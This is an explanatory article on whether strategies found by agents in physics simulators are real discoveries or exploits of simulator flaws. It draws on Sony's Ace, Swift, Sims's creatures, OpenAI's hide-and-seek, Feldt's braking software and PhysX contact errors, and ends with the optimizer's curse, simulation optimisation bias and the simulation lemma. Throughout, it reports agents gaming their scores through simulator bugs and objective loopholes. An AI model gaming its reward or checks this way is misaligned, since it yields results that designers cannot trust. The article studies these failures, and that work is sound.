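# Whether agents trained in simulators discover facts about the world or about the simulator

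## What is a discovery made in a simulator?

Researchers often search for new behaviour inside a simulator, a program that computes the next state of a modelled environment from its current state and an action. An agent is whatever acts in that environment, such as a virtual robot, a drone or an imaginary animal. The search regularly produces strategies that nobody taught the agent. Some later work on real machines, and others work only because the simulator's physics is wrong.

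The serves of Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, are among the successes. In *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026) took the toss from human demonstrations and used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding, to design the stroke. In simulation, the algorithm varied the racket's angle and speed to improve the ball's landing point, speed and spin. Expert players then judged the serves on the real robot, and the team kept the ones the players found difficult. In matches under official rules in April 2025, Ace scored 16 points directly from its serves against five elite players, who together scored eight directly from theirs. It won three of those five matches and lost both of its matches against professionals. An improved Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, according to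 Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

Karl Sims had used the same general method in 1994 to breed virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, trace the trick to an arithmetic error in the program that gave twitching creatures energy from nowhere, so no real machine could swim this way. After Sims fixed the program, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

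### How a simulator computes motion

In the narrow sense set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, a simulation starts from the state of a system at some moment, meaning the value of every variable in the model. It calculates the state a moment later, then repeats the process from each new state. In robotics, the physics engine does most of these calculations. It is the part of the simulator that computes motion, contact and friction. The time step is the amount of simulated time each calculation covers, often a few thousandths of a second.

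Real motion has no steps, so stepping is always an approximation. The crudest recipe is the Euler method, which Sims used at first. It treats velocity and acceleration as constant for the length of the step, *h*:

new position = position + *h* × velocity

new velocity = velocity + *h* × acceleration

The resulting error can be much larger for fast motion than for slow motion. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should have constant energy, but the two lines above multiply its energy by 1 + *h*²ω² at every step, where ω is its frequency in radians per second. With a step of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second has about 1.5 times its starting energy after one second, while one that bounces five times a second has roughly 12,000 times its starting energy. A creature's limb in water is not a spring, but what happened to Sims fits the same pattern, in which slow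 movement looks nearly right and rapid twitching becomes a source of power.

A physics engine also needs a contact model, a rule for what happens when two bodies touch. In real contact, materials deform and surfaces stick, slip and let go. Dürr and colleagues simplify the ball's contact with the table to an instantaneous touch at a single point. The ball keeps a fraction of its vertical speed, which they set at 0.98 minus 0.02 for every metre per second of impact speed, so a ball coming down at 3 metres per second leaves at 2.76. A friction coefficient of 0.25 then determines whether the ball slides or grips. If it grips, its forward speed changes by two-fifths of the speed at which its underside was slipping over the table, and its spin changes to match. The racket's rubber is harder to describe, so the team fitted its bounce to data from games and added a small neural network to correct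 the remaining error.

### How the search works

In reinforcement learning, an agent searches by trial and reward. It follows a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions and is usually a neural network. The designers define a reward, a number that scores what happens after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained the racing drone Swift this way. Its policy receives 31 numbers, which give the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It returns four numbers, which set the total thrust and three rates of rotation. The reward increases when the drone gets closer to the gate, keeps the gate in its camera's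 view and flies smoothly, while a crash subtracts five points and ends the attempt. A second network estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this estimate as the expected reward. With 100 simulated drones flying in parallel, 100 million steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

Artificial evolution starts with a population of candidates, each a piece of data that describes a controller, a body or, as with Sims, both. The simulator runs every candidate, and a fitness function gives it one score for the whole trial, such as how far a robot walked before it fell, rather than feedback along the way. The program copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards most of the rest and repeats the process.

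Both methods use only scores, so they cannot tell whether a high score comes from good swimming or from errors in the simulator's arithmetic.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"In simulator M, strategy S achieves R" is a claim about a program, so anyone with the program can check it by running S. Claims of this kind are as true of Sims's twitching swimmers as of Ace's serves, because the swimmers really did go that fast in their simulator.

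"In the world, S achieves R" needs an extra premise, that M is right about the features on which S depends. M can omit other features or get them wrong. Ace's simulator contains no model of how a human opponent behaves, but the path of a serve to the far side of the table does not depend on one. It depends on drag, spin and bounce, which the team had measured. The twitching swimmers depended on how the program handled energy in very fast movement, and the program handled it incorrectly.

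Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, showed that the premise can hold for one strategy and fail for another on the same robot in the same simulator. Their four-legged robot's gait depended on two numbers, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten evolutionary runs averaged 1,294 mm in simulation. On the real robot they averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some must have transferred far better than others. The team then ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator to map the whole range of gaits. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both and looked similar in both. The gaits that transferred poorly were those in which the feet slipped, which the contact model handled badly, and fast, unstable ones in which small errors grow.

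Whether a simulator is accurate therefore depends on what it is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the question as whether a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose, and some purposes require more accuracy than others. A robot that stacks boxes has no opponent, but one that plays a competitive game does, and Conti (2026), writing about the physics models behind Ace, points out that the opponent can exploit any inaccuracy.

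Roboticists have names for most of this. The reality gap is the whole set of differences between a simulator and the physical system it stands for. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the performance gap, which concerns a single policy π:

performance gap = | J(π in simulation) − J(π in reality) |

Here J is the policy's expected total reward. If the reward is distance, the gap for the average best gait of Mouret and colleagues is 883 mm. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that nobody can remove the reality gap entirely or needs to, because a policy that tolerates the differences between the simulator and the world will still work. Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy or design from simulation on a physical system, and it is "zero-shot" if nothing is retrained on that system.

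A simulator artefact is a result that depends on a feature of the simulator which the world lacks, and an exploit is a strategy that scores well by relying on such a feature. An objective loophole is a strategy that scores well in a way the designer did not intend, without relying on such a feature. When Sims rewarded his land creatures for average speed, he got tall, stiff ones that fell over. Real towers fall over too, so the strategy would also have scored well in a perfect simulator.

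In a game such as Go, the rules in the program are the whole game, so a claim about the program is also a claim about the game and needs no extra premise.

### Where a simulator departs from the world

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap by the part of the system they affect: dynamics, perception, actuation and overall design. Sorting them by the kind of mistake is more useful for judging a discovery.

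Numerical error means the program does not accurately solve its own equations, as with Sims's Euler steps. Programming bugs can be included in this category.

A simulator with simplified physics uses equations that leave out some real effects. Most robot simulators, for example, treat limbs as perfectly rigid, although real limbs bend and vibrate under load.

Sensing or information is unrealistic when a simulated agent gets data that a real machine could not, or gets cleaner data than a real machine would. For example, a simulator may end a trial using exact collision data that no real robot has. Dürr and colleagues used such privileged information carefully. During training, the network that evaluated the policy received the ball's true state, but the policy itself received only noisy, delayed measurements like those it would get at a real table.

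Finally, training in a simulator leaves out some situations. Kaufmann and colleagues never trained Swift to recover from a crash, which human pilots sometimes manage. An omission can also change what the agent learns to do. Without a model of human opponents, Dürr and colleagues could not train Ace to win points, so they trained it on single shots, with rewards for returning the ball in a particular way. Still, an agent can sometimes cope with a gap in its training. Balls that clip the net are rare and hard to simulate, but in one recorded case Ace's movement began to change 49 milliseconds after the ball touched the net, in time to return it.

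Engineers check simulators in two ways that roughly correspond to these mistakes. Verification means checking whether the program solves the chosen equations correctly. Engineers can compare its output with an exact solution, where one exists, or shrink the time step and see whether the answer converges. For the weight that bounces five times a second, cutting the step from a hundredth to a thousandth of a second reduces the false gain in energy from a factor of about 12,000 to about 2.7. Such a test could have cast doubt on Sims's swimmers without an experiment in real water.

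Validation means checking whether the equations are the right ones for the purpose, mainly by comparing the simulator's results with observations. Simplified physics, unrealistic sensing and missing situations are all validation problems. Using a smaller time step will not reveal them, since a leg modelled as rigid stays rigid at any step size.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that the two checks cannot be separated so neatly. Modellers choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes because an error in the equations cancels an error in the stepping. A case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues supports his objection. Simulated soft robots drifted quickly across the ground because a long time step let their lowest parts sink into it, and the physics engine then pushed them back up without any effort from the robot. The sinking was a numerical error and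 the push came from the contact model. The researchers addressed both by changing how the program chose its time step and increasing the damping at the ground. Winsberg's point means that passing only one check is weak evidence, but the distinction between them is still useful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has claimed otherwise.

### New to whom?

"Discovery" also implies that something is new, and a strategy can be new to the agent, to its designers or to human practice.

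Novelty to the agent is easy to achieve, because a policy that starts from random settings discovers everything it ends up doing, including things every drone pilot already knows.

Lehman and colleagues use "surprise" to mean novelty to the designers, an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenters expected. They acknowledge that this is a fact about the experimenters' own experience. The surprise can still be genuine when the experimenters wrote every line of the program, because the results of many programs can't be predicted without running them. Lehman and colleagues also adopt a common definition of creativity, on which an invention must be both original and effective. Applying this definition to a simulated strategy requires specifying where the strategy is effective. Sims's twitching, for example, was original but effective only in his simulator.

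In the strongest sense, a discovery is something new to human practice, and this is the hardest sense to establish. After watching one of Ace's shots, Kinjiro Nakamura, who played table tennis at the 1992 Olympics, said "I didn't think it was possible", and added that a human might now be able to do it too. That is one person's view of one shot, though he is well placed to judge.

Even then, a machine may do something new only because its hardware allows it. Swift beat human champions in 15 of 25 races, in drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion as theirs. Part of its advantage was a reaction time of about 40 milliseconds, which no pilot can learn to match; expert pilots average 220. But Swift also flew tighter turns. In the hardest manoeuvre on the track, a descending half-loop, the humans were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise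 that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of the course, while human pilots plan no more than one gate ahead. If they are right, a human pilot could try to copy the tighter line.

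## What simulator flaws have agents exploited?

Most documented exploits come from two collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues gathered 32 from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 from across machine learning. Many of the anecdotes don't involve simulators. Those that do differ mainly in which part of the simulation program was wrong.

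### Energy from the time step

Sims's twitching swimmers drew their power from the Euler method, which multiplies the energy of a bouncing weight by 1 + *h*²ω² at every step. The factor follows from a few lines of algebra. Take a weight of one kilogram at position *x* with velocity *v*, on a spring that accelerates it by −ω²*x*. Its energy is *E* = ½*v*² + ½ω²*x*². One Euler step gives:

new *x* = *x* + *hv*

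new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

Putting these into the formula for energy produces two terms in *xv*, which cancel, and leaves:

new *E* = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²) + ½*h*²ω²(*v*² + ω²*x*²) = (1 + *h*²ω²) *E*

The extra term is never negative, so the errors cannot average out. With a step of 0.01 seconds and ω = 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 bounces a second, each step adds 1% to the energy. After 100 steps, or one second of simulated time, the energy is about 2.7 times its initial value.

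A swimmer also loses energy to drag from the water. If drag slows the weight at a rate of *c* times its velocity, the average energy factor per step becomes 1 + *h*²ω² − *hc*. The false gain then outweighs the drag only when *h*ω² is greater than *c*. With the same step and a drag of 4 per second, this happens above 20 radians per second. A creature can therefore gain energy by twitching fast enough, although it still loses energy, as it should, when it paddles slowly. This is probably also why the creatures twitched small parts of their bodies, since a light part on a stiff joint vibrates faster than a heavy one.

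The flaw is easy to remove for the spring. If the program calculates the new velocity first, then uses it to move the weight, the energy wobbles around its true value instead of growing, as long as *h*ω is below 2. Sims's finished program used a more elaborate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step. The swimmers' speed had revealed that they were exploiting the flaw. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also mentions a video reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

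### Errors when bodies touch

When a simulator moves solid bodies in time steps, they often end up overlapping. The physics engine then has to push them apart with a force that no muscle or motor supplies.

When Sims selected creatures for jumping, some exploited a flaw in the collision code. They knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a particular way, and the resulting error threw them into the air.

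Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that drifted across the ground by sinking into it. To save computing time, the simulator chose the length of its time step based on the robot's body, using shorter steps for bodies with many cells because it treated them as less stable. In effect, a robot's body plan set the accuracy of the simulation that scored it. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them the long steps they needed to sink in. Among other repairs, the researchers raised the minimum size of a robot.

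Something similar happened during the development of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb over the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine NERO used.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning find such errors too. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The arena contained walls, as well as boxes and ramps that agents could grab or lock in place. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching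 objects.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million after that the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. None of these strategies relied on faulty physics, but another did. According to OpenAI's account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and it went through the wall, where the seekers could not reach it.

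### A force with nothing to push against

Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last new strategy. After 380 million games, however, the seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the hiders' shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

In the hide-and-seek arena, agents could surf on boxes because the command to move applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was on the ground, and nothing received an equal push in the opposite direction. An agent that held on to the box beneath it therefore took the box along. This would not work on a real floor, where a person moves forward by pushing something else backward, usually the ground. A person standing on a box can push only against the box, so the two together stay in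 place.

Box surfing resulted from a mistake in the design of the agents' movement. Dharna and colleagues describe it as a bug in the physics simulator, but MuJoCo only computed the effects of the force it was given, and switching to another physics engine would not have corrected the mistake. Allowing the force only when an agent stood on the ground might have corrected it.

### Numbers and formulas pushed too far

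Some exploits rely on values that a programmer never expected to occur. Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft that hook a cable on landing. The cable unwinds from two drums, and a computer controls how hard the brakes press on them. According to Feldt (1999), *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, the software had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, some arriving at up to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It also had to keep the deceleration below 2.8 g and the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons.

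Feldt expected this to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once in 1997. The programs applied so much force that it overflowed, exceeding the largest number the simulator could store and rolling over to zero, as 65,535 plus one does in a 16-bit counter. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to braking that would have torn a real aircraft apart. Feldt became suspicious because the programs were too good too early and reached the same result in very different ways. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he looked at the simulator.

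William Punch worked with a group of physicists to search for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested formula for the forces between atoms. The best arrangement put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their formula was presumably accurate for the distances at which carbon atoms normally sit, but the search wasn't restricted to those distances.

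### Cases from 2026

The physics engines that roboticists use today still make contact errors. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, built a monitor that records every step of a simulated robot test and flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It can also replay a test with only one setting changed. In one test, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. The cause falls between two video frames, so a video shows only the flight.

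Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a constant in version 5.3.1 of PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine. PhysX uses triangles to find the distance between two shapes, and the constant makes it treat any triangle with an area below about 1.7 square centimetres as a line. That limit is large enough to affect small pieces of a basket's thin wall. As a result, the engine typically calculated that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 millimetres when they were not touching, and it removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step. This requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the typical change of 4.4 metres per second that the monitor recorded. PhysX 5.4.0 uses a limit nearly 3,000 times smaller by area. With that limit, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 tests instead of 89, and the monitor flagged no ejections.

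This flaw mostly hurt the policy. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included an ejection, as did 19 of its 216 successes. Most of those successes involved the basket, where a can that flies up may land back inside. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 19 with a limit on how fast the engine could separate the bodies, ten failed. Those ten successes were simulator artefacts, but they came more from luck than strategy. Training a policy on its score in this simulator would favour avoiding the flaw over exploiting it.

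The flaws an agent can encounter also depend on the physics engine. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present. The can flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and in 5% in MuJoCo, which removes an overlap gradually over several steps.

Agents learn to use simulator flaws when doing so helps them complete a task. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) describes policies trained by reinforcement learning to handle simulated objects with joints, such as a bag with a movable handle. Where the joints behaved implausibly, the policies repeatedly applied force to counteract them and completed the task. The paper therefore treats successful training as evidence that a policy can learn to use the object in that simulator, not that the object moves correctly.

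A flaw can also make a task too easy without producing visibly odd behaviour. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a soft contact model, which lets bodies overlap slightly, may allow a part to slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. It recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step, stricter numerical tolerances or altered contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds. This check takes little compute and would probably have caught Cheney's soft robots, but not box surfing, where the unsupported force is present at any step size. Simulators learned from data also have exploitable errors, as *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found with a walking robot.

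### When the score is at fault

Some of the best-known stories in these collections do not involve a simulator flaw. For example, Sims's land creatures grew tall because taller creatures moved farther when they toppled. If a rigid pole topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half its height. Over a trial of ten simulated seconds, its average speed is a twentieth of its height per second, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

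Peter Krcah also had to revise his score for jumping creatures. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were towers that stood still. He then scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose above the ground. When he watched the creatures that now scored almost ten times better, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot upward. Neither exploit relied on an error in the simulated physics.

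Loopholes in an objective can occur even without a simulator. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved electronic circuits on a real board to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. According to Dharna and colleagues, the two researchers found that the circuit had become a radio receiver, using the board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The score covered only 2 milliseconds at a time, and the signals were stable enough over that period to pass.

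A strategy is a loophole rather than an exploit if it would still score well with perfect physics. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar line between gaming the score and exploiting the environment, but they sometimes classify a case by how the researchers fixed it. In an early version of hide-and-seek, for example, the floor had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues count this as a weakness of the environment because the fix involved both adding walls and changing the reward. It is a loophole by the perfect-physics test, because running away with a wall breaks no law of motion and would work on any sufficiently large field.

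The test does not settle every case. Sumeet Batra and colleagues searched for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move forward, and turned off the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell. The robot dropped to the ground at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor. Real people can shuffle along like that, but the researchers described the movement as "kind of like it's gliding". A real robot might not glide as well, depending on the friction at its hips, and the anecdote includes no check of that friction.

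Physics errors and scoring loopholes need different repairs. Correcting the physics does not close a scoring loophole. If designers change the score to block an exploit of a physics error, the error stays in the engine, where another strategy may trigger it.

### What the anecdotes can't show

The two collections show that exploits happen with different search methods, in different engines and over three decades, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody submitted runs in which nothing strange happened. OpenAI's post on hide-and-seek says that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine, but this is an experienced team's impression rather than a count.

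The published cases may exaggerate how spectacular exploits usually are and miss most of the ordinary ones, because nearly all of them came to light when something looked absurd or a score was too good to be true. An error that made a walking robot 10% faster would attract much less attention. The slipping gaits that Mouret and colleagues found on their four-legged robot were similarly hard to notice, and it took trials on the real machine to expose them.

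Zhou and colleagues report how often contact errors occur during tests. Their monitor flagged 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 tests across 50 tasks, or about 4%. On the five container tasks, it flagged 59 of 260, or 23%. In MuJoCo, with different policies, it flagged two of 400 tests in one benchmark and five of 300 in another. These rates don't measure exploitation, which also requires that the policy gain from the error and that its training favour it for that reason.

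### Exploits as discoveries about software

A simulator exploit is misleading about the world, but it reveals a real flaw in the program. Lehman and colleagues call this "automated bug discovery". Some of these findings are useful beyond the project that produced them. For example, the bug that let NERO's robots climb walls could affect any other game built on the same engine.

Researchers can confirm a simulator flaw with a controlled experiment, as Zhou and colleagues did for PhysX. They took the positions of the bodies from 20 false contacts and gave them to PhysX outside the simulator, and it returned all 20 errors. When they used the smaller limit, it returned none of the errors, and the measured depth of four real contacts did not change.

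However, the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, written by people, set off the same ejections, so learning was not essential in that case. Search is most useful for finding inputs that no person would think of trying, such as a braking force too large to store or a collision between two corners of the agent's own body.

Feldt turned his experience with the braking system into a method. He ran an evolutionary search 25 times under each of 16 settings, kept the best program from every run and tested all 400 on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. He then plotted how many programs failed on each combination to see where the problem was hard. Many programs failed with light, fast aircraft, usually by slightly exceeding the limit on deceleration. Some did better on that limit but overran the runway, and others did the reverse, which suggested that the two requirements conflicted.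 No program overloaded the cable, so Feldt proposed asking whether a weaker, cheaper one would do. Lehman and colleagues credit his work with helping to start search-based software engineering, which uses search algorithms to test and improve programs.

Feldt also warned that such a map may reflect the programs more than the problem. His evolved controllers had no memory they could use freely, and he thought the difficult areas might change if they had such memory.

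## Why does optimisation find a simulator's errors?

Some of the flaws in the last section were large, such as the collision error that threw jumping creatures into the air. But a search can mislead its designers even when every error is small and as likely to lower a policy's score as to raise it. This is because the designers keep the policy with the highest score, and a policy is more likely to score highest if the simulator's errors happen to favour it.

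### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a team has many policies that would all do equally well on the real robot. The simulator gives each a score equal to its true value plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the team picks a policy before seeing any scores, its score will be right on average, but the highest score will exceed the true value by an average of about 1.5 with 10 policies, 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000. Because the policies are equally good, the winner's lead is entirely due to error.

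This example is only illustrative, since real policies differ in quality and real simulator errors need not be independent or normal. For errors that are, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for anything from two candidates to 100 million:

average of the highest error ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

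Here *n* is the number of candidates. The result grows slowly, and going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds only about 1.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens when people choose between options using imperfect estimates of their value. The effect doesn't require equally good options or a bell curve, only that each option's error averages zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the policy with the highest score W and the policy that is truly best B. Then:

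score of W − true value of W ≥ score of W − true value of B ≥ score of B − true value of B

The first step holds because B's true value is at least as high as W's, and the second holds because W's score is at least as high as B's. The scores don't affect which policy is B, so the last quantity averages zero. On average, then, the winner's score is either too high or exactly right.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

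The highest estimate is inflated less when the options differ in quality. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart, according to the 2007 correction to their paper (the original gave 0.22 and 0.05). With values 2 apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 92% of the time, so an inflated estimate does not necessarily mean a bad choice.

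Errors that all the policies share also do less harm. If a simulator's gravity is slightly too weak, every jumping policy scores too high, but their ranking may hardly change. Similar policies probably share many of their errors, so picking the best of 10,000 variations on one gait may be like picking the best of far fewer independent candidates.

Rare, large errors make the effect much worse. Suppose one policy in a thousand triggers a flaw that adds 50 to its score, while every other policy scores 0.05 too low. The average error is almost zero. A search through ten policies has about a 1% chance of including one that triggers the flaw, but a search through 10,000 is almost certain to include one. The errors behind Sims's twitching swimmers and Feldt's overflowing brakes look more like this than like errors drawn from a bell curve. A training algorithm also doesn't try policies at random.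 Once a policy gains a little reward from a flaw, the algorithm makes the actions that led to that reward more likely.

Retesting the winning policy from new random starting positions can reveal that it was merely lucky, but it offers little protection against the simulator's errors, because the same simulator will repeat them. Researchers outside robotics often overlook this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to improve decisions. All but two judged how well the resulting policy would work using a model estimated from data, a method that tends to overstate the benefit.

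### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) developed a version of this argument for robots in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator has adjustable parameters, such as mass, friction and delay, and they call each combination of values a domain. They use domain randomisation, which means training a single policy on many domains drawn at random from a probability distribution.

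Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected total reward of a policy with settings θ in domain ξ. The designers want a policy that does well on average across the whole distribution, but they can train it on only *n* sampled domains, ξ₁ to ξₙ. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as:

bias = E[ max over θ of (1/*n*) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

E is the average over random draws of the domains. The first term is how good the best policy looks on the sampled domains, averaged over those draws. The second is the best result any single policy can achieve across the whole distribution.

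The bias can't be negative because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of an average, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Take the policy with the best average score across the whole distribution. The search could choose this policy on any sample, so the highest score on that sample is at least as high as this policy's score. Averaged over all samples, the highest score is the first term of the formula and this policy's score is the second, so the first term is at least as large as the second.

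A made-up example with three policies and two equally common kinds of floor shows the bias at work:

| Policy | Score on grippy floor | Score on slippery floor | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the designers sample one floor, the search chooses A or B, with a score of 10. The best true average is 6, so the bias is 4. The chosen policy truly averages 5, so its score is 5 too high. On average, this overestimate is always at least as large as the bias, because the bias is measured against the best possible policy and the chosen policy may be worse.

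If the designers sample two floors, they get two of the same kind half the time, and a specialist wins with 10. Otherwise they get one of each, and C wins with 6. The highest score now averages 8, so the bias is 2. With four floors the bias is 1.25, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

Muratore and colleagues prove that adding domains never increases the bias. Given *n* + 1 domains, leaving out each one in turn gives *n* + 1 smaller sets. Each smaller set can have its own best policy, but the full set must share a single policy, so the best score on the full set can't exceed the average of the best scores on the smaller sets.

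The paper's example is a person in a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible and can change only how far the spring stretches. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was about 0.9 metres in height.

### When to stop training

Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real task, because that would require knowing the best possible policy. Muratore and colleagues designed an algorithm called SPOTA that estimates how far a policy falls short of the best one:

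1. Train a candidate policy on a set of random domains.
2. Train several reference policies, each starting from the candidate and using a fresh set of domains.
3. Run the candidate in each reference policy's domains, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Resample these differences many times to calculate an upper confidence limit on the average shortfall.
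5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, use more domains and start again.

On average, with ideal reference policies, the estimated shortfall equals the true shortfall plus the simulation optimisation bias. Neither term can be negative, so a small estimate means both are small.

However, reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a reference policy will be close to optimal. Some reference policies do worse than the candidate even in their own domains. When this happens, SPOTA substitutes a better reference policy if it has one, and otherwise counts the candidate's shortfall as zero. If all the reference policies are mediocre, the candidate can pass too easily.

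Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They compared SPOTA with EPOpt, another method that uses random domains, and with ordinary reinforcement learning in a single domain based on the manufacturer's figures. None of the policies trained on the real machines. Each had 40 trials on the ball-balancer and ten on the cart-pole.

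The policies trained in a single domain solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two ball-balancer trials and every cart-pole trial. The policies trained on random domains worked in most cases. This is better evidence for training on many domains than for the stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and its policies also transferred.

### Errors that every domain shares

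SPOTA's guarantee extends to the real machine only if the machine is effectively another draw from the distribution that produced the simulated domains. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a physical system. Their cart-pole may have violated this assumption. The reality gap was larger there for every policy, which they suspected was due to effects missing from their model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. If they were right, sampling more domains would not have helped, because none would have included those effects.

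The same problem would arise with box surfing in hide-and-seek. Agents trained across thousands of combinations of mass and friction could still surf, because the faulty movement command would be the same in every combination. The simulation optimisation bias could still shrink towards zero, because it measures how much a policy depends on the particular domains sampled and leaves out errors that all the domains share.

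### How errors add up over time

A different result, the simulation lemma, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two environments, such as a simulator and the world, if they differ only slightly at each step. The lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, does not require the real system to come from any distribution.

The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ*ᵗ* times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the planning horizon is roughly 100 steps. Let ε be the most by which the two environments can disagree about the probability of any outcome of a single action. If they give the same rewards, between 0 and R, the version of the lemma in Mahajan and Zhang (2023),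 *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, becomes:

| value in simulation − value in reality | ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

No policy can have a value above R/(1 − γ). Dividing by this maximum shows how large the difference can be relative to the best possible value:

largest difference, as a share of the maximum value = ε × γ/(1 − γ)

At each step, the simulator can put a share ε of the probability in the wrong place. At worst, that share leads to a future worth nothing instead of the maximum. The same error can recur at every step, and adding up the steps gives the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1% per step could therefore change a policy's value by up to 9.9% of the maximum. An error of 1% could change it by up to 99%, so the limit would rule out almost nothing.

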